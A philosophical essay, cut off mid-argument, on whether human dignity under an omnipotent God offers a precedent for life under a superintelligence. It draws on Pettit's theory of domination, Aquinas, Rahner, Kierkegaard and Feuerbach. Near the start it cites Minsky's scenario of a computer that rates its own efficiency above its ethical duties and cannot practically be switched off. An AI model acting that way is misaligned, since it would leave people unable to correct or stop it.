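# Dependence on an All-Powerful God and Human Dignity: A Precedent for Life under a Superintelligence?

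## Kinds of dependence, kinds of dignity, and the argument from precedent

A superintelligence is an artificial agent that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain and that humans could not overpower. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, an MIT computer scientist and early leader of artificial intelligence research, told a journalist that once computers got control, people might never get it back. People "would survive at their sufferance", he said, and with luck the machines might keep them as pets.

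Jews, Christians and Muslims have long held that every human being already lives at the discretion of a greater power. Classical theism is the view that God is all-powerful, perfectly good, sovereign and dependent on nothing. If it is true, people can neither resist nor escape God. Believers have mostly not found this degrading, and many hold that people get their dignity from depending on God. Critics reply that worship, obedience and being at another's mercy are incompatible with freedom, or with moral autonomy (governing one's conduct by one's own moral judgement), however good the master. If the believers are right, Minsky's pets may have less to fear for their dignity than the word "pets" suggests. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Morgan Luck have disagreed about this in print.

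Minsky's remark about sufferance appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a report on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and the hopes of the people around it. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, which did not happen. The remark directly follows a scenario in which a computer runs the nation's economy or its nuclear defences and comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky thought unplugging it would not help much, because switching off a system that defends a country is like cutting off the country's food supply.

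In the same article, Darrach also worried that the telephone and power grids, the airlines and the mail would break down without their computers, a more ordinary dependency that already existed. This is reliance on equipment, like a country's reliance on its roads. Minsky's remark was instead about dependence on another agent that decides what becomes of people.

### Three relations of dependence

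The word "dependence" covers at least three relations, and people who argue about God or about machines often slide from one to another.

Dependence for existence means relying on another, at every moment, for one's being and powers. The nearest everyday case is an unborn child, which for months lives and grows only because its mother's body supplies it with oxygen and food, mostly without any decision on her part. The comparison is imperfect because the child eventually manages without her, whereas theists hold that creatures always depend on God.

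A person is at another's mercy when she cannot resist, escape or control what the other may do to her. A woman who accepts a lift at night from a much stronger stranger is at his mercy once the doors lock, even if he is thoroughly decent and drops her at her door. She does not owe him her existence, and she has no duty to obey him.

Owing obedience is different again, because someone can have the right to command without superior strength. A footballer ought to accept the referee's decision, although the referee did not create him and could not overpower him. Worship goes further than obedience, because the worshipper honours someone as supremely worthy. It has no good everyday parallel, but it resembles the footballer's duty in that believers regard it as due to God, and a thing can be due to someone whether or not he could punish a refusal.

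Theists usually claim that all of these relations hold between people and God. A superintelligence would by definition have people at its mercy, but the definition doesn't make it the source of their existence (people would have built it) or entitle it to obedience. So if a theologian argues persuasively that receiving one's life from God is no disgrace, that conclusion may not apply to a machine that has people in its power, because the theologian may be describing a relation that no machine has to anyone.

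### Worth and standing

"Dignity" is also ambiguous. Dignity as worth belongs to every human being, and no one's treatment of them can remove it. The Catholic Church teaches a religious version of this idea. The Vatican's 2024 declaration *Dignitas Infinita* takes up Pope Francis's statement that human dignity exists "beyond all circumstances". The *Irish Catholic* newspaper's guide to the declaration explains that people have this "ontological" dignity simply because they exist and because God wills, creates and loves them, and that they cannot lose it whatever evil they do. On this account, human worth comes from dependence on God.

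Dignity as standing means being able to live as one's own master among others, without servility or fear of a superior's whim. Other people can take it away. It differs from what the Vatican calls social dignity, which concerns living conditions such as extreme poverty, because someone who is well fed and well housed may still have to ask permission for everything.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, has spent three decades reviving the Roman republican idea that freedom means having no master. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) recalls that Roman republicans took it for granted that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree. Suppose the master lets his slave choose his work, keep his earnings and marry whom he likes, and never hits him. The slave is worth as much as his master, as he would be under a cruel one, but he lacks equal standing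 because he has everything he enjoys only with the master's permission. The master may change his mind, or die and leave him to a cruel nephew, so the slave would be prudent to keep him in a good mood. Pettit's objection applies even if the master's goodwill never wavers, because the slave can choose as he wishes only because the master wants him to be able to, which leaves the master in ultimate control.

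The example raises a problem for anyone who defends dependence on the grounds that people keep their worth. People also keep their worth under the cruellest human master, so if "God's power does not degrade us" means only that human worth survives it, the same defence would excuse that master's power. A defender of life under God, or under a machine, also has to address people's standing.

### Domination, arbitrary power and the eyeball test

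Pettit's name for what the slave suffers is domination. He defined it in his book *Republicanism* (1997), and Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes the definition as the seminal one. Someone has dominating power over another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. they have the capacity to interfere with the other;
2. they can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

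Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says a person interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the idea with a bicycle. Someone can run it over, slash its tyre so that the owner must repair it before riding, or persuade a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles. Domination is defined as requiring only the capacity to interfere, so a person can be dominated without ever being interfered with. Pettit compares this to a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them when he likes.

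Pettit calls power arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot control it or effectively contest it. He does not mean that it is capricious or unjust, as the word suggests in ordinary speech, so even a wise and just ruler holds arbitrary power if nobody can stop him. This matters for the religious case because believers take everything God does to be just, and just conduct alone does not make a ruler's power less arbitrary in Pettit's sense.

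Any uncontrolled power over someone's choices is a flaw, but Pettit thinks it becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving about and changing jobs. He also thinks domination requires an agent that already has such power. The possibility that some agent might one day acquire power over people is a reason to worry, in proportion to its likelihood, but it is not yet domination, so a superintelligence that nobody has built dominates no one. Once it existed and was aware of its power, it would immediately satisfy Pettit's conditions, even if it never used the power and even if people didn't know about it.

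Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection against others a free person needs. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that another's power of interference would justify. Protection need not be absolute; social norms and the prospect of ostracism, along with the law, may be enough to restrain the strong. The test depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, whatever they actually feel. A timid citizen who trembles before an official with no hold over her passes, while a slave who defiantly stares his owner down fails. Pettit also sets aside deference that has some other source, such as the wish to win a person's affection. It seems to follow that bowing to God out of love or admiration does not in itself make a believer servile. It is harder to say whether God's power gives the believer good reason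 to bow even without that love or admiration.

Many philosophers reject parts of this. Some feminist critics object that, on Pettit's account, even loving carers count as dominating their dependents, because the power to care for someone is also a power to harm them. Pettit has accepted that parents in a state of nature, caring or not, dominate their children. The alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Eva Kittay, is that unequal power over a dependent becomes domination only when the stronger party abuses it. On that view, neither God nor a friendly superintelligence (one that is well disposed to humans, whether or not they can control it) would dominate us just by having power over us. But the view also risks implying that a kind master does not dominate his slaves. Pettit's defenders reply instead that laws reduce a carer's domination by penalizing abuse.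 This works well for parents and nurses, but no court could penalize God or a machine that humans cannot overpower.

Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans have misidentified the wrong altogether. In Pettit's account of their dispute, Kolodny holds that the deeper objection to slavery and caste is to ranking beneath another person, and that only individual, natural persons can stand in that relation. If so, a superintelligence could hardly subordinate anyone, because it is not a human being. The same might be true of God. But Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right, so his view does not remove the worry. Pettit's own account remains the most useful one for testing the precedent, because it was built around an unfailingly kind master, the case that a defender of benevolent power most needs to distinguish from his own.

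### The argument from precedent

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to set out the argument that the religious case is a precedent for life under a superintelligence:

1. The God of classical theism has power over people that they cannot resist, escape or control.
2. Living under that power does not degrade them.
3. So living under a power that one cannot resist, escape or control does not degrade people as such.
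4. A friendly superintelligence would also have power over people that they could not resist, escape or control.
5. So living under a friendly superintelligence need not degrade them.

The modest form of the argument stops at step 3. The strong form goes on to step 5.

A person can use either form of the argument without believing in God. They need only judge that if such a God existed, life under him would not be degrading, and an atheist may well think so. But someone may be surer that being kept by a benevolent machine would be degrading. If they see no relevant difference between the two cases, they will conclude that life under God would be degrading too. An anti-theist, who holds that it would be better in some or all respects if God did not exist, might welcome that conclusion.

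The modest form is good reasoning if step 2 is true. "Overwhelming power always degrades the people under it" is a universal claim, and one exception refutes it. A critic who objects to a friendly superintelligence merely because people would survive only if it allowed them to is relying on that universal claim, and must then name something else that makes the machine's power degrading. But if step 2 means that people under God keep their worth, it is true but doesn't support the argument, as the salt mine shows. If it means that receiving one's existence from God is no disgrace, it concerns a different relation from the one in steps 1 and 3. The modest form needs the bolder claim that people at God's mercy keep their standing, which the critics of worship and obedience attack.

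The strong form has a further gap. Step 3 establishes that irresistible power is not enough on its own to degrade, but it leaves open whether any particular irresistible power degrades. The phrase "need not" in step 5 makes this gap easy to miss, because it can mean "this isn't guaranteed to be degrading", which follows, or "there is nothing degrading here to object to", which doesn't. Similarly, surgery shows that cutting a person open does not in itself wrong them, but it doesn't follow that a well-meaning neighbour may do it. The surgeon's cutting is acceptable because the patient consents and the surgeon is skilled, and the neighbour's good intentions supply neither consent nor skill.

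So the strong form needs the extra premise that a friendly superintelligence shares whatever feature makes God's power harmless to human standing. Some theologians identify that feature as God's perfect goodness, God's right to command, or a covenant that people have accepted. Others point to non-competitive agency, the idea that God is the source of each creature's own powers, so God's action and the creature's do not displace each other. If only a creator could have the relevant feature, the precedent does not support the strong form, though the modest form is unaffected.

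Goodness looks like the most promising candidate, since a friendly superintelligence is by definition well disposed. But the kind master is well disposed too, and on Pettit's account his slave is still unfree. Anyone who relies on goodness must therefore explain why God's goodness makes his power harmless when the master's does not, perhaps because God's cannot fail, and then show that a machine's friendliness could have the same quality. It may also be that no single feature is enough, and that God's power would be harmless only because he is at once good, the creator and entitled to rule. In that case a superintelligence with only one of those features would be in the position of the neighbour with the knife.

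## Dependence on God as the source of the creature's own powers

One way to defend life under God is to deny that God's power competes with human power. On this view, people have dignity because they depend on God, who gives them at every moment their reason, choice, love and whatever else makes a person worthy of respect. The best-known version comes from the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar. Aquinas set out objections to his own view before answering them, and these already include several modern complaints about dependence.

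### Existence as a continuing gift

In *The special effects of the divine government*, question 104 of the *Summa*'s first part, Aquinas distinguishes two ways one thing can preserve another. A man who keeps a child from falling into the fire preserves her by removing a danger, and she would go on existing without him as long as she stayed clear of the flames. Other things cannot exist at all without their preserver, and Aquinas thinks every creature depends on God in this way. He therefore rejects the common picture of a creator as a builder who finishes a house and leaves it standing, which he considers as an objection.

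Aquinas's argument distinguishes causing a thing to come about from causing it to be. A builder makes a house by putting cement, stones and wood together, but the nature of those materials, which he did not make, keeps it standing. Aquinas also observes in *Summa Contra Gentiles* that human art takes its materials from nature, and nature receives its own from God. He then compares water and air. Water stays hot for a while after the fire goes out because it can take on heat as its own, while air goes dark as soon as the sun stops lighting it because it cannot take on light in the same way. Creatures resemble the air, because nothing in the nature of a horse or a human being guarantees that any exist. Only God exists by his own nature. The physics is medieval, but a song illustrates the same dependence, since it lasts only as long as the singer sings.

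It follows that even God could not make a creature that keeps itself in existence, as Aquinas says explicitly. This helps explain why believers have seldom found their dependence on God humiliating. A servant is humiliated when someone keeps him below a position he could have held, but no one has withheld self-sufficiency from human beings, since no creature could have it.

Aquinas also concludes that God, who created freely, is free to stop sustaining what he created. God could annihilate a thing simply by ceasing to give it existence, and Aquinas holds that this would not lessen God's goodness. He then argues that God in fact annihilates nothing, since preserving things better displays his power and goodness. This reassures creatures about what God will do, but gives them no protection if he were to will otherwise. A tenant whose landlord may end the lease on any day is in a similar position,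 even if the landlord never thinks of ending it. So dependence for existence, as Aquinas understands it, also puts people at God's mercy, and nothing in question 104 is meant to show that being at his mercy is harmless.

### How the creature's action stays its own

If God keeps everything going at every moment, it may seem that only God ever does anything. Some Muslim theologians of the Ash'arite school came close to accepting this. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) argued in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* that when cotton touches fire and burns, people see the burning accompany the contact but never see the contact cause it. He attributed the burning to God, a view philosophers call occasionalism. The Ash'arites still held people responsible for what they do, reasoning that God creates a human act and the person "acquires" it.

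Aquinas thinks occasionalism belittles God's power, which al-Ghazali wanted to protect. In *Whether God works in every agent*, he considers the claim that God in the fire, and not the fire itself, does the heating. He calls this impossible, partly because a maker who cannot give his products working powers is weaker than one who can. He adds that the powers creatures seem to have would be pointless if they achieved nothing. And since a thing exists for the sake of its activity, a world of idle things would have no purpose. So the more power one ascribes to God, the more one should expect creatures to have real powers of their own.

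Aquinas explains how God and the creature can both act by comparing them to a craftsman and his axe. The axe cuts because it is sharp, and the craftsman cuts by applying it. God does more than the craftsman, since he also gives things their powers and keeps them in being. Aquinas thinks one action can come from a primary and a secondary agent, though not from two agents of the same order. Two people pushing a stalled car divide the work, so the harder one pushes, the less the other has to do. A woman writing a letter does not divide the work with her pen, because the whole letter comes from both. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas likewise says that God and natural causes each produce the whole effect. Kerr (2024), in *Primary Causality, Providence, and Scripture*, understands God's primary causality as his being the source of all actuality, not as the first push in a series.

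When Aquinas asks *Whether God has immediate providence over everything*, he answers that God plans every detail himself but carries out the plan through creatures. A human king needs ministers because he cannot manage alone. God has no such need, and gives creatures "the dignity of causality" out of abundant goodness, because it is good for them to be causes. This is an attractive thought, and it gives dependence a part in making creatures worthy of honour. But it gives them little standing in Pettit's sense, because they have no say in the plan, like ministers whose king has settled every detail beforehand.

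Axes and fires have no will, so the human case needs further argument. Aquinas holds that a sheep flees a wolf by instinct, whereas a person compares courses of action, and reason can favour any of them. He then considers a hard objection, that whatever is free causes its own movement, so the will is not free, since God moves it. He replies that a person does move herself by her free will, but need not be the first cause of herself to do so. Just as God does not make natural causes unnatural by moving them, he does not make voluntary causes involuntary, but causes them to be voluntary.

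Later in the *Summa*, Aquinas compares the will with a stone to explain why God, unlike a hypnotist, can move the will from outside and leave its movement voluntary. A man can throw a stone upwards, but that is not the stone's natural movement, because in Aquinas's physics only the cause of a thing's nature can give it its natural movement. God alone is the cause of the will, so only he can move it in this way. Other people have to work on it with arguments, bribes, threats or drugs. It is degrading for a human being to control another's will because the controller interferes with a will he did not give. If Aquinas is right, that reason does not apply to God.

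### One act of forgiveness, told two ways

Suppose Ruth's brother emptied their dying mother's bank account, and ten years later Ruth decides to forgive him. She is a believer, and she thanks God for it.

On a competitive account, Ruth's forgiving takes a certain amount of causal work, which she and God divide between them. Perhaps her own good nature did most of it, and God did the rest when her resentment returned. The more God did, the less Ruth did. She deserves full credit only if God did none of it, and if God did all of it, she was a puppet. So the more sincerely she thanks God, the less she can respect herself for forgiving.

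On a non-competitive account, one can explain Ruth's decision as fully as any other, with no gap for God to fill. She remembers her brother as a boy, sees how ashamed he is, thinks about it for a month and rings him up. God is the reason she exists at all, with the power to weigh things up and choose, and the reason she is now exercising that power. Without God she would not act more independently, because she would not exist. The forgiving comes wholly from Ruth and wholly from God, so she can both thank God for it and be proud of it.

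Karl Rahner, a German Jesuit and one of the most influential Catholic theologians of the twentieth century, turned this into a general principle in *Foundations of Christian Faith* (1976). Between creatures, more dependence usually means less autonomy. The more a colony relies on the mother country's money and troops, for example, the less it governs itself. Between God and a creature, Rahner holds, dependence and autonomy grow in direct proportion, so the creature that depends most radically on God is also the most genuinely itself. He thinks people learn what such a relation is by experiencing themselves as free and as answerable to God for what they do, rather than by deducing it from a neutral idea of causation. For Christians the supreme example is Jesus, whose humanity they believe to be closer to God than anyone else's and no less human for it.

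Someone without that experience may feel that Rahner has described the relation he needs without showing that it is possible. Kathryn Tanner, an American theologian, set herself a more modest task in *God and Creation in Christian Theology: Tyranny or Empowerment?* (1988). She did not try to explain how God acts. She looked for the rules that theologians with very different philosophies had followed when they spoke coherently about God and creatures, much as a linguist looks for the grammar that speakers follow, and she found two:

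1. Do not describe God as simply the same kind of thing as creatures, and do not describe him as simply their opposite.
2. Do not limit God's creative agency in its scope or its manner, but speak of it as reaching everything directly.

A theologian who treats God as a very large creature gives him room that others might have had. Tanner also bans treating God and the world as simple opposites. If God is whatever the world is not, he can be present only where creatures are not, so God and creatures compete again. The second rule forbids supposing that any part of the creature's life lies beyond the reach of God's creating.

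"God overrode Ruth's resentment" breaks Tanner's first rule because it treats God as a stronger party in the same quarrel. "God did some of it and she did the rest" breaks the second because it leaves a part of her act in which God is not at work. "She forgave him freely, and God gave her the forgiving" follows both rules. The rules show that believers can say this without the second clause contradicting the first. But rules about how to speak cannot establish that what people say is true, and a critic may suspect that the sentence sounds coherent only because the rules forbid follow-up questions.

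### Why nobody else could be depended on in this way

Friedrich Schleiermacher, a Protestant theologian in Berlin, started from human experience. In section 4 of *The Christian Faith* (second edition, 1830–31), he observes that people are always aware both of being affected by things, which gives them a feeling of dependence, and of acting on things, which gives them a feeling of freedom. They have both feelings, in varying proportions, towards anything in the world, because they can always act back on it. Children influence their parents, and citizens influence their country. Schleiermacher even thinks people exert some minute influence on the stars, in the same sense in which the stars influence them. So neither the world nor anything in it can be the object of a feeling of absolute dependence.

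Schleiermacher argues that nobody can feel absolutely free, since people always act on material they did not produce and did not give themselves existence. When they reflect on this, they become aware that their whole existence, including their own activity in affecting other things, comes from elsewhere. He calls that source "God".

Absolute dependence therefore differs in kind from the dependence of a child or a slave. A slave's master acts on him from outside, and the slave can act on the master in return, if only feebly. A believer depends on God for the very activity with which she acts on others. Hegel, Schleiermacher's colleague in Berlin, mocked the idea in 1822, saying that if religion were a feeling of dependence, a dog would be the best Christian. The objection fails because a dog's dependence on its owner is the ordinary, reciprocal kind, and only a creature conscious of acting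 freely could notice that its freedom was given to it.

Schleiermacher's argument also distinguishes God from human masters and from any superintelligence, since people could act back on a machine to some degree. But it shows only that absolute dependence is unlike servitude, and he needs a further reason to think it is better. A prisoner can act back on his jailer by refusing to eat, which gives him at least a little protection, while on Schleiermacher's account people cannot act back on God at all.

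In a journal entry of 1846, the Danish philosopher Kierkegaard writes that the greatest good anyone can do for another being is to make it free, and that only omnipotence can do this. He admits that this sounds odd, because people expect unlimited power to make others dependent. His central claim, quoted in Frawley's *The Doctrine of Creatio Ex Nihilo in the Thought of Søren Kierkegaard*, is that "one human being cannot make another person wholly free", because whoever has power is "himself captive in having it". A rich uncle who pays for his nephew's education may want the nephew to be independent, but he remains the man who paid. He may enjoy the nephew's gratitude or resent its absence, and the nephew feels the tie either way. Finite givers always keep some hold on what they give, because their own position depends partly on having given it.

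God has nothing to gain or lose from his gifts, so he alone can give without keeping a hold on the recipient. Kierkegaard writes that omnipotence can withdraw itself even as it gives, which makes the creature independent. Kierkegaard adds that if people had even the slightest existence apart from God, God could not make them free, presumably because God would then be acting on something that already existed, as human beings do. On Frawley's account, God's causality is not relative to ours, so his acts do not cancel human choices.

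Here "withdraw" must mean that God holds back the power a benefactor ordinarily has over the person he helps. It cannot mean what it meant in Aquinas, where the creature ceases to exist if God withdraws. Kierkegaard too says, in *Practice in Christianity*, that without God the world would be nothing in a single moment. On this reading, the argument explains why receiving everything from God need not make people his clients, which non-competition alone does not explain.

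It is less convincing as an account of what Kierkegaard's God does. Kierkegaard also believes that creation gives God authority over people and that they owe him unconditional obedience. According to Frawley, Kierkegaard calls the refusal to obey "presumption". An uncle who pays his nephew's fees and then expects obedience in everything still has a great deal of control over him. Kierkegaard might answer that God asks for obedience for the sake of the person who obeys and gains nothing from it. That shows God has no selfish motive, but not that the recipient is independent in the sense a republican would care about.

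### The image of God

Jews and Christians have a more direct reason for thinking that people owe their worth to God. According to Genesis, God created human beings in his own image, and a later chapter gives this as the reason no one may shed human blood. Egyptian and Mesopotamian writers had described kings as images of a god, and many biblical scholars think Genesis extends the royal title to everybody. In the Mishnah, the earliest major collection of rabbinic law and teaching, Rabbi Akiva says that human beings are beloved because God created them in his image, and that God showed them still greater love by telling them so. In the Qur'an, which does not use the phrase "image of God", God declares that he has honoured the children of Adam.

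The Second Vatican Council, which brought the world's Catholic bishops together in the 1960s, used the idea against modern atheism. Some atheists held that people can be free only if there is no God above them. In section 21 of *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the bishops replied that acknowledging God is in no way hostile to human dignity, since that dignity is rooted and perfected in God. *Dignitas Infinita* lists the convictions on which Christians base human dignity, and the first is that the Creator has imprinted his image on every person.

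This makes human worth secure against other people. If a state or a majority conferred it, they could also take it away. Catholic theologians would also deny that God can revoke it as a bank can declare its banknotes worthless, because they locate dignity in what a person is. God gives people a nature that has worth, rather than attaching worth to them. But if worth lies in human nature itself, an atheist can recognise it too, and *Dignitas Infinita* allows that reason alone can do so. God then explains where human worth came from, but people can recognise it without accepting that explanation. So the doctrine supports the claim that people get their worth from a God on whom they depend, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim that their worth consists in depending on him.

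Aquinas interprets the image of God in a way that brings worth closer to standing. In the prologue to the second part of the *Summa*, he says that human beings are images of God because they too are the source of their own actions, with free will and control over what they do. On this interpretation, God is most visible in people when they are in charge of themselves, so someone who treats them as tools also insults God. This is a strong objection to human masters, but it is awkward to apply to God, who on Aquinas's account moves the will that makes people his images.

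### Feuerbach: God grows rich as people grow poor

The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach thought that believers mistake their own powers for gifts from God. In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), he argues that people take the best of their own nature, such as reason, love and will, remove the limits it has in any one individual, and imagine the result as another being. He compares the process to the circulation of the blood, with human nature flowing out of people into God and returning to them as grace. Because these qualities were theirs to begin with, people must first deny to themselves everything they credit to God. "To enrich God, man must become poor," he writes. Marx and Bakunin later built on this argument.

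Feuerbach's accusation combines two claims. The first is that God is only an idea people form by enlarging themselves, in which case there is no God to depend on. But God could exist even if people did form their idea of him that way. The second claim is that whatever believers give to God they take from human beings. Aquinas had denied this six centuries earlier, when he argued against the occasionalists that stripping creatures of their powers belittles the power of the God who made them. So Ruth can thank God that she forgave without calling herself incapable of forgiving.

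Feuerbach could fairly answer that he was describing believers as he found them. A good deal of Christian preaching does make people small so that God can be great. Luther, in *The Bondage of the Will* (1525), presents a strongly competitive picture, comparing the human will to a beast of burden that goes where its rider wants, with God and Satan as the rival riders. Rahner and Tanner can call such language a mistake. Tanner argues in her book that theologians who had absorbed modern assumptions about independent human power lost the older rules and ended up defending God at the expense of human beings, or the reverse. This concedes a lot to Feuerbach about the history, but it also limits his charge to some believers, which is less than he set out to prove.

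A Feuerbachian who accepts non-competition might still object that Ruth's generosity is only on loan. A borrower exists before the loan and might have had money of her own, but there was no Ruth before God's gift who could have become indebted to him. Her generosity makes her the person she is, so it belongs to her as much as anything could. The objection is stronger if it is about God's freedom to end the gift, because Aquinas himself insists on that freedom.

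### Is this determinism under another name?

Theological determinism is the view that God determines every event in the history of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* notes that many theists who are not determinists also say that God's plan covers everything, because he foresees and permits what people freely do. Determinists differ in believing that God decrees each event unconditionally, so that nothing outside him moves him to choose one outcome over another.

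Critics suspect that this is what non-competition amounts to. If God gives Ruth her forgiving, he could presumably have given her a refusal instead, and then she would have refused. Aquinas considered the objection that an agent no one can resist moves things of necessity, and that no one can resist God. In the Catholic Treasury Network's paraphrase of his reply, the will under God's movement "necessarily acts, but it does not act necessarily", because God moves free things to act freely. On this account Ruth forgives freely, but she may still want to know whether she could have hung up on her brother, given what God was doing.

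Opponents of determinism can strengthen the worry by adapting a familiar argument about physical causes. Ruth has no control over what God decrees, and if God has decreed that she will forgive, she cannot fail to forgive, so it was never up to her. Hugh McCann, a philosopher who believes that God causes human actions, replies that the argument wrongly imagines God doing something to Ruth. He compares God to a novelist, who "never makes her creatures do something; she only makes them doing it". On his view, God creates Ruth forgiving in a single act, so there is never an undecided Ruth for God to push towards the telephone. The comparison with a puppet therefore fails, because a puppet exists before anyone pulls its strings. But the decree is still outside Ruth's control, and the encyclopedia points out that anyone who isn't troubled by that has little reason to be troubled by determination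 through natural causes either.

In a 1994 essay, Tanner went further than McCann. She described God's causality as universal and impossible for creatures to hinder or redirect, but held that one can still affirm "a very strong libertarian version" of human freedom, which is incompatible with determinism. She reasoned that God does not intervene in the created order as one more cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for her view. If God's determining is so unlike every other kind that "if God wills it, it happens" doesn't hold in any ordinary sense, then, as Thomas Tracy objected, the analogy with ordinary causes fails and no one knows what the claim means. If it does hold in something like the ordinary sense, Tanner has to answer the usual arguments against combining determinism with freedom.

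Some theologians would accept the first option without embarrassment. Herbert McCabe, an English Dominican, denied that God is an "existent among others" and held that when people act freely, nothing other than themselves causes them to act. It is reasonable to say that creatures should not expect to understand how a creator acts, but the less Ruth understands what it means for God to cause her decision, the less she can be reassured by McCabe's claim that it leaves her free.

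A determinist can instead accept the second option and defend a kind of freedom that is compatible with determination. On Lynne Rudder Baker's account, Ruth forgives freely if she wills to forgive, wants to have that will, has it because she wants it, and would still have had it if she had known where the wanting came from. A believer who thinks she knows where it came from, and is glad, can easily meet the last condition. Someone who rejected the wish on learning that God had planted it would not be free by the same test. So whether God's causing her will makes Ruth unfree would depend partly on her own attitude to God, and a critic will ask whether God caused that attitude too.

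Other theists reject the determinism. They hold that God sustains Ruth and all her powers but lets her choose how to use them. Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a French Dominican, thought this impossible, because God would then learn from Ruth what she had done and so depend on her. "God is either determining or determined," he wrote. Eleonore Stump rejects the dilemma with examples of knowledge in which the knower neither causes the fact nor is affected by it, such as God's knowledge that he himself exists. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these examples are necessary truths, whereas Ruth might not have forgiven. A God who leaves the choice to her probably does depend on her for something, if only for his knowledge of what she chooses. This version fits best with Ruth having a say of her own, but it gives up part of the complete dependence that Aquinas and Rahner set out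 to defend.

Derk Pereboom, at the other extreme, thinks theological determinism rules out the freedom that would make people deserve praise or blame, but that much of religious life could continue without that freedom. For instance, he understands forgiveness as resolving not to treat someone's past conduct as a reason to stay at odds with them. Ruth can do this whether or not her brother was free to leave the money alone.

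The brother's theft is the harder part of the story for anyone who thinks God determines everything. If God caused Ruth to forgive, he also caused her brother to steal. Aquinas compares sin to a limp, in which the soul supplies the power to move and the crooked leg causes the lameness. On his view, God causes whatever is real in a sinful act but not its defect. But a God who determines everything also determined that the leg would be crooked. Peter Byrne objects to Paul Helm's determinism on these grounds, since Helm's God plans and necessitates murders so that good may come of them, which traditional moral theology forbids people to do. Helm's defenders reply that a God who merely permits murders he could prevent faces nearly the same objection.

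So non-competition and determinism are different claims, although one person can hold both. Non-competition rules out a God who forces Ruth's will against its own inclination, which determinism as such does not. But it allows a God who determines her inclinations, and this affects how well the theory protects her standing. A God who authors Ruth's choices never has to interfere with them in Pettit's sense, for instance by threatening or deceiving her, but only because he controls what she does more completely than any master could by interfering.

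## Serving God alone as freedom from human masters

Another defence of life under God starts by admitting that he is a master. The Hebrew Bible calls Moses the Lord's *eved*, Paul introduces himself as Christ's *doulos*, and the Qur'an calls Muhammad God's *ʿabd*. All three words can mean "slave" as well as "servant". Jewish and Muslim parents have for centuries named their sons Obadiah and Abdullah, which both mean "servant of God". Believers regard the title as an honour, partly because they think a person who belongs to God cannot belong to anyone else.

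### The claim in three traditions

The Jewish form of the argument comes from a law about debt and poverty. Biblia's *Leviticus 25:47–55* deals with an Israelite who becomes so poor that he sells himself to a resident foreigner. His family may buy him back at a price that falls as the jubilee, a general release every fiftieth year, comes closer. The foreigner must not treat him harshly, and if nobody redeems him, he and his children go free in the jubilee. The reason, given in verse 55, is that the Israelites are God's servants, whom he brought out of Egypt. The medieval commentator Rashi explains this as a point of property law, since God's deed of purchase has the earlier date.

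The rabbis extended the verse to ordinary jobs. In the *Babylonian Talmud, Baba Metzia, 10a*, the third-century teacher Rav rules that a hired worker may quit even in the middle of the day. In Sefaria's translation of the same page, Rav Nahman traces this right to Leviticus, where God says that the Israelites are his slaves, "and not slaves of slaves". According to Ohr Somayach's *Bava Metzia 9-15*, later Jewish law also forbids a Jew to contract to work for someone for more than three years, because a longer commitment comes close to bondage. Another rabbinic passage says that a Hebrew slave who refuses his freedom has his ear pierced because that ear heard God at Sinai claim the Israelites as his servants, yet he went and found himself another master.

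But this protection covers only Israelites. A few verses earlier, Leviticus allows them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their children. Israelites are not fully protected either, because God's earlier claim on them does not void a sale to another master. The Chabad commentary *Whose Slaves are We?* explains that a Jew may not sell himself to a non-Jew, but that if he does, the sale is valid and his relatives must redeem him.

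Paul bases his version on Christ's death. In 1 Corinthians 7 he writes that a slave who becomes a Christian is the Lord's freedman, and a free person who becomes one is Christ's slave. He adds, "You were bought with a price; do not become slaves of human beings." But Paul has just told everyone to stay in the condition in which God called them, so this is not clearly a call to free slaves. His advice to slaves who have the chance of freedom is so compressed in Greek that some translators take it to mean "use the chance" and others "make the most of your slavery".

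Martin Luther understood this freedom as inward. *The Freedom of a Christian* (1520) opens by calling a Christian both "a perfectly free lord of all, subject to none" and a dutiful servant of all, subject to everyone. The freedom belongs to the soul, which faith in God's promise makes independent of anything that can happen to the body. The Christian, who no longer has to earn salvation, serves his neighbour freely. Five years later, peasants in Swabia demanded an end to serfdom because Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood, lowly and great alike. Luther thought many of their other complaints were fair, but he answered that they were turning Christian freedom into something of the flesh, and pointed out that Abraham had owned slaves.

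In Islam, acknowledging one God means refusing other lords. The Qur'an invites Jews and Christians to agree with Muslims that "none of us shall take others as lords besides God" (3:64). Muslim historians report that Rib'i ibn Amir, an envoy to the Persian commander Rustam, told him that God had sent the Muslims to bring people out of the service of God's servants and into the service of God. Al-Qushayri, an eleventh-century Sufi (a teacher of Islam's mystical tradition), applies the idea to inner life in his *Epistle*. He defines freedom as not being under the yoke of created things, such as money, reputation or other people's approval, and says that its real meaning lies in complete servanthood to God. In his view, a sane person who believes he has become free by outgrowing obedience has abandoned his religion.

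The Qur'an also gives the servant a high office. In 2:30 God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth, a word that can mean "deputy" or "successor". In 17:70 he says that he has honoured the children of Adam and preferred them to much of his creation. Many modern Muslims conclude that every human being is God's deputy, which leaves nobody with a special claim to be his deputy over the rest. But the English word "caliph" comes from *khalifa*, and from early on some rulers called themselves God's deputy to claim obedience from everyone else.

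### What carries the argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning is short:

1. Every human being belongs wholly to God.
2. God has not given or shared his ownership of anyone to or with another human being.
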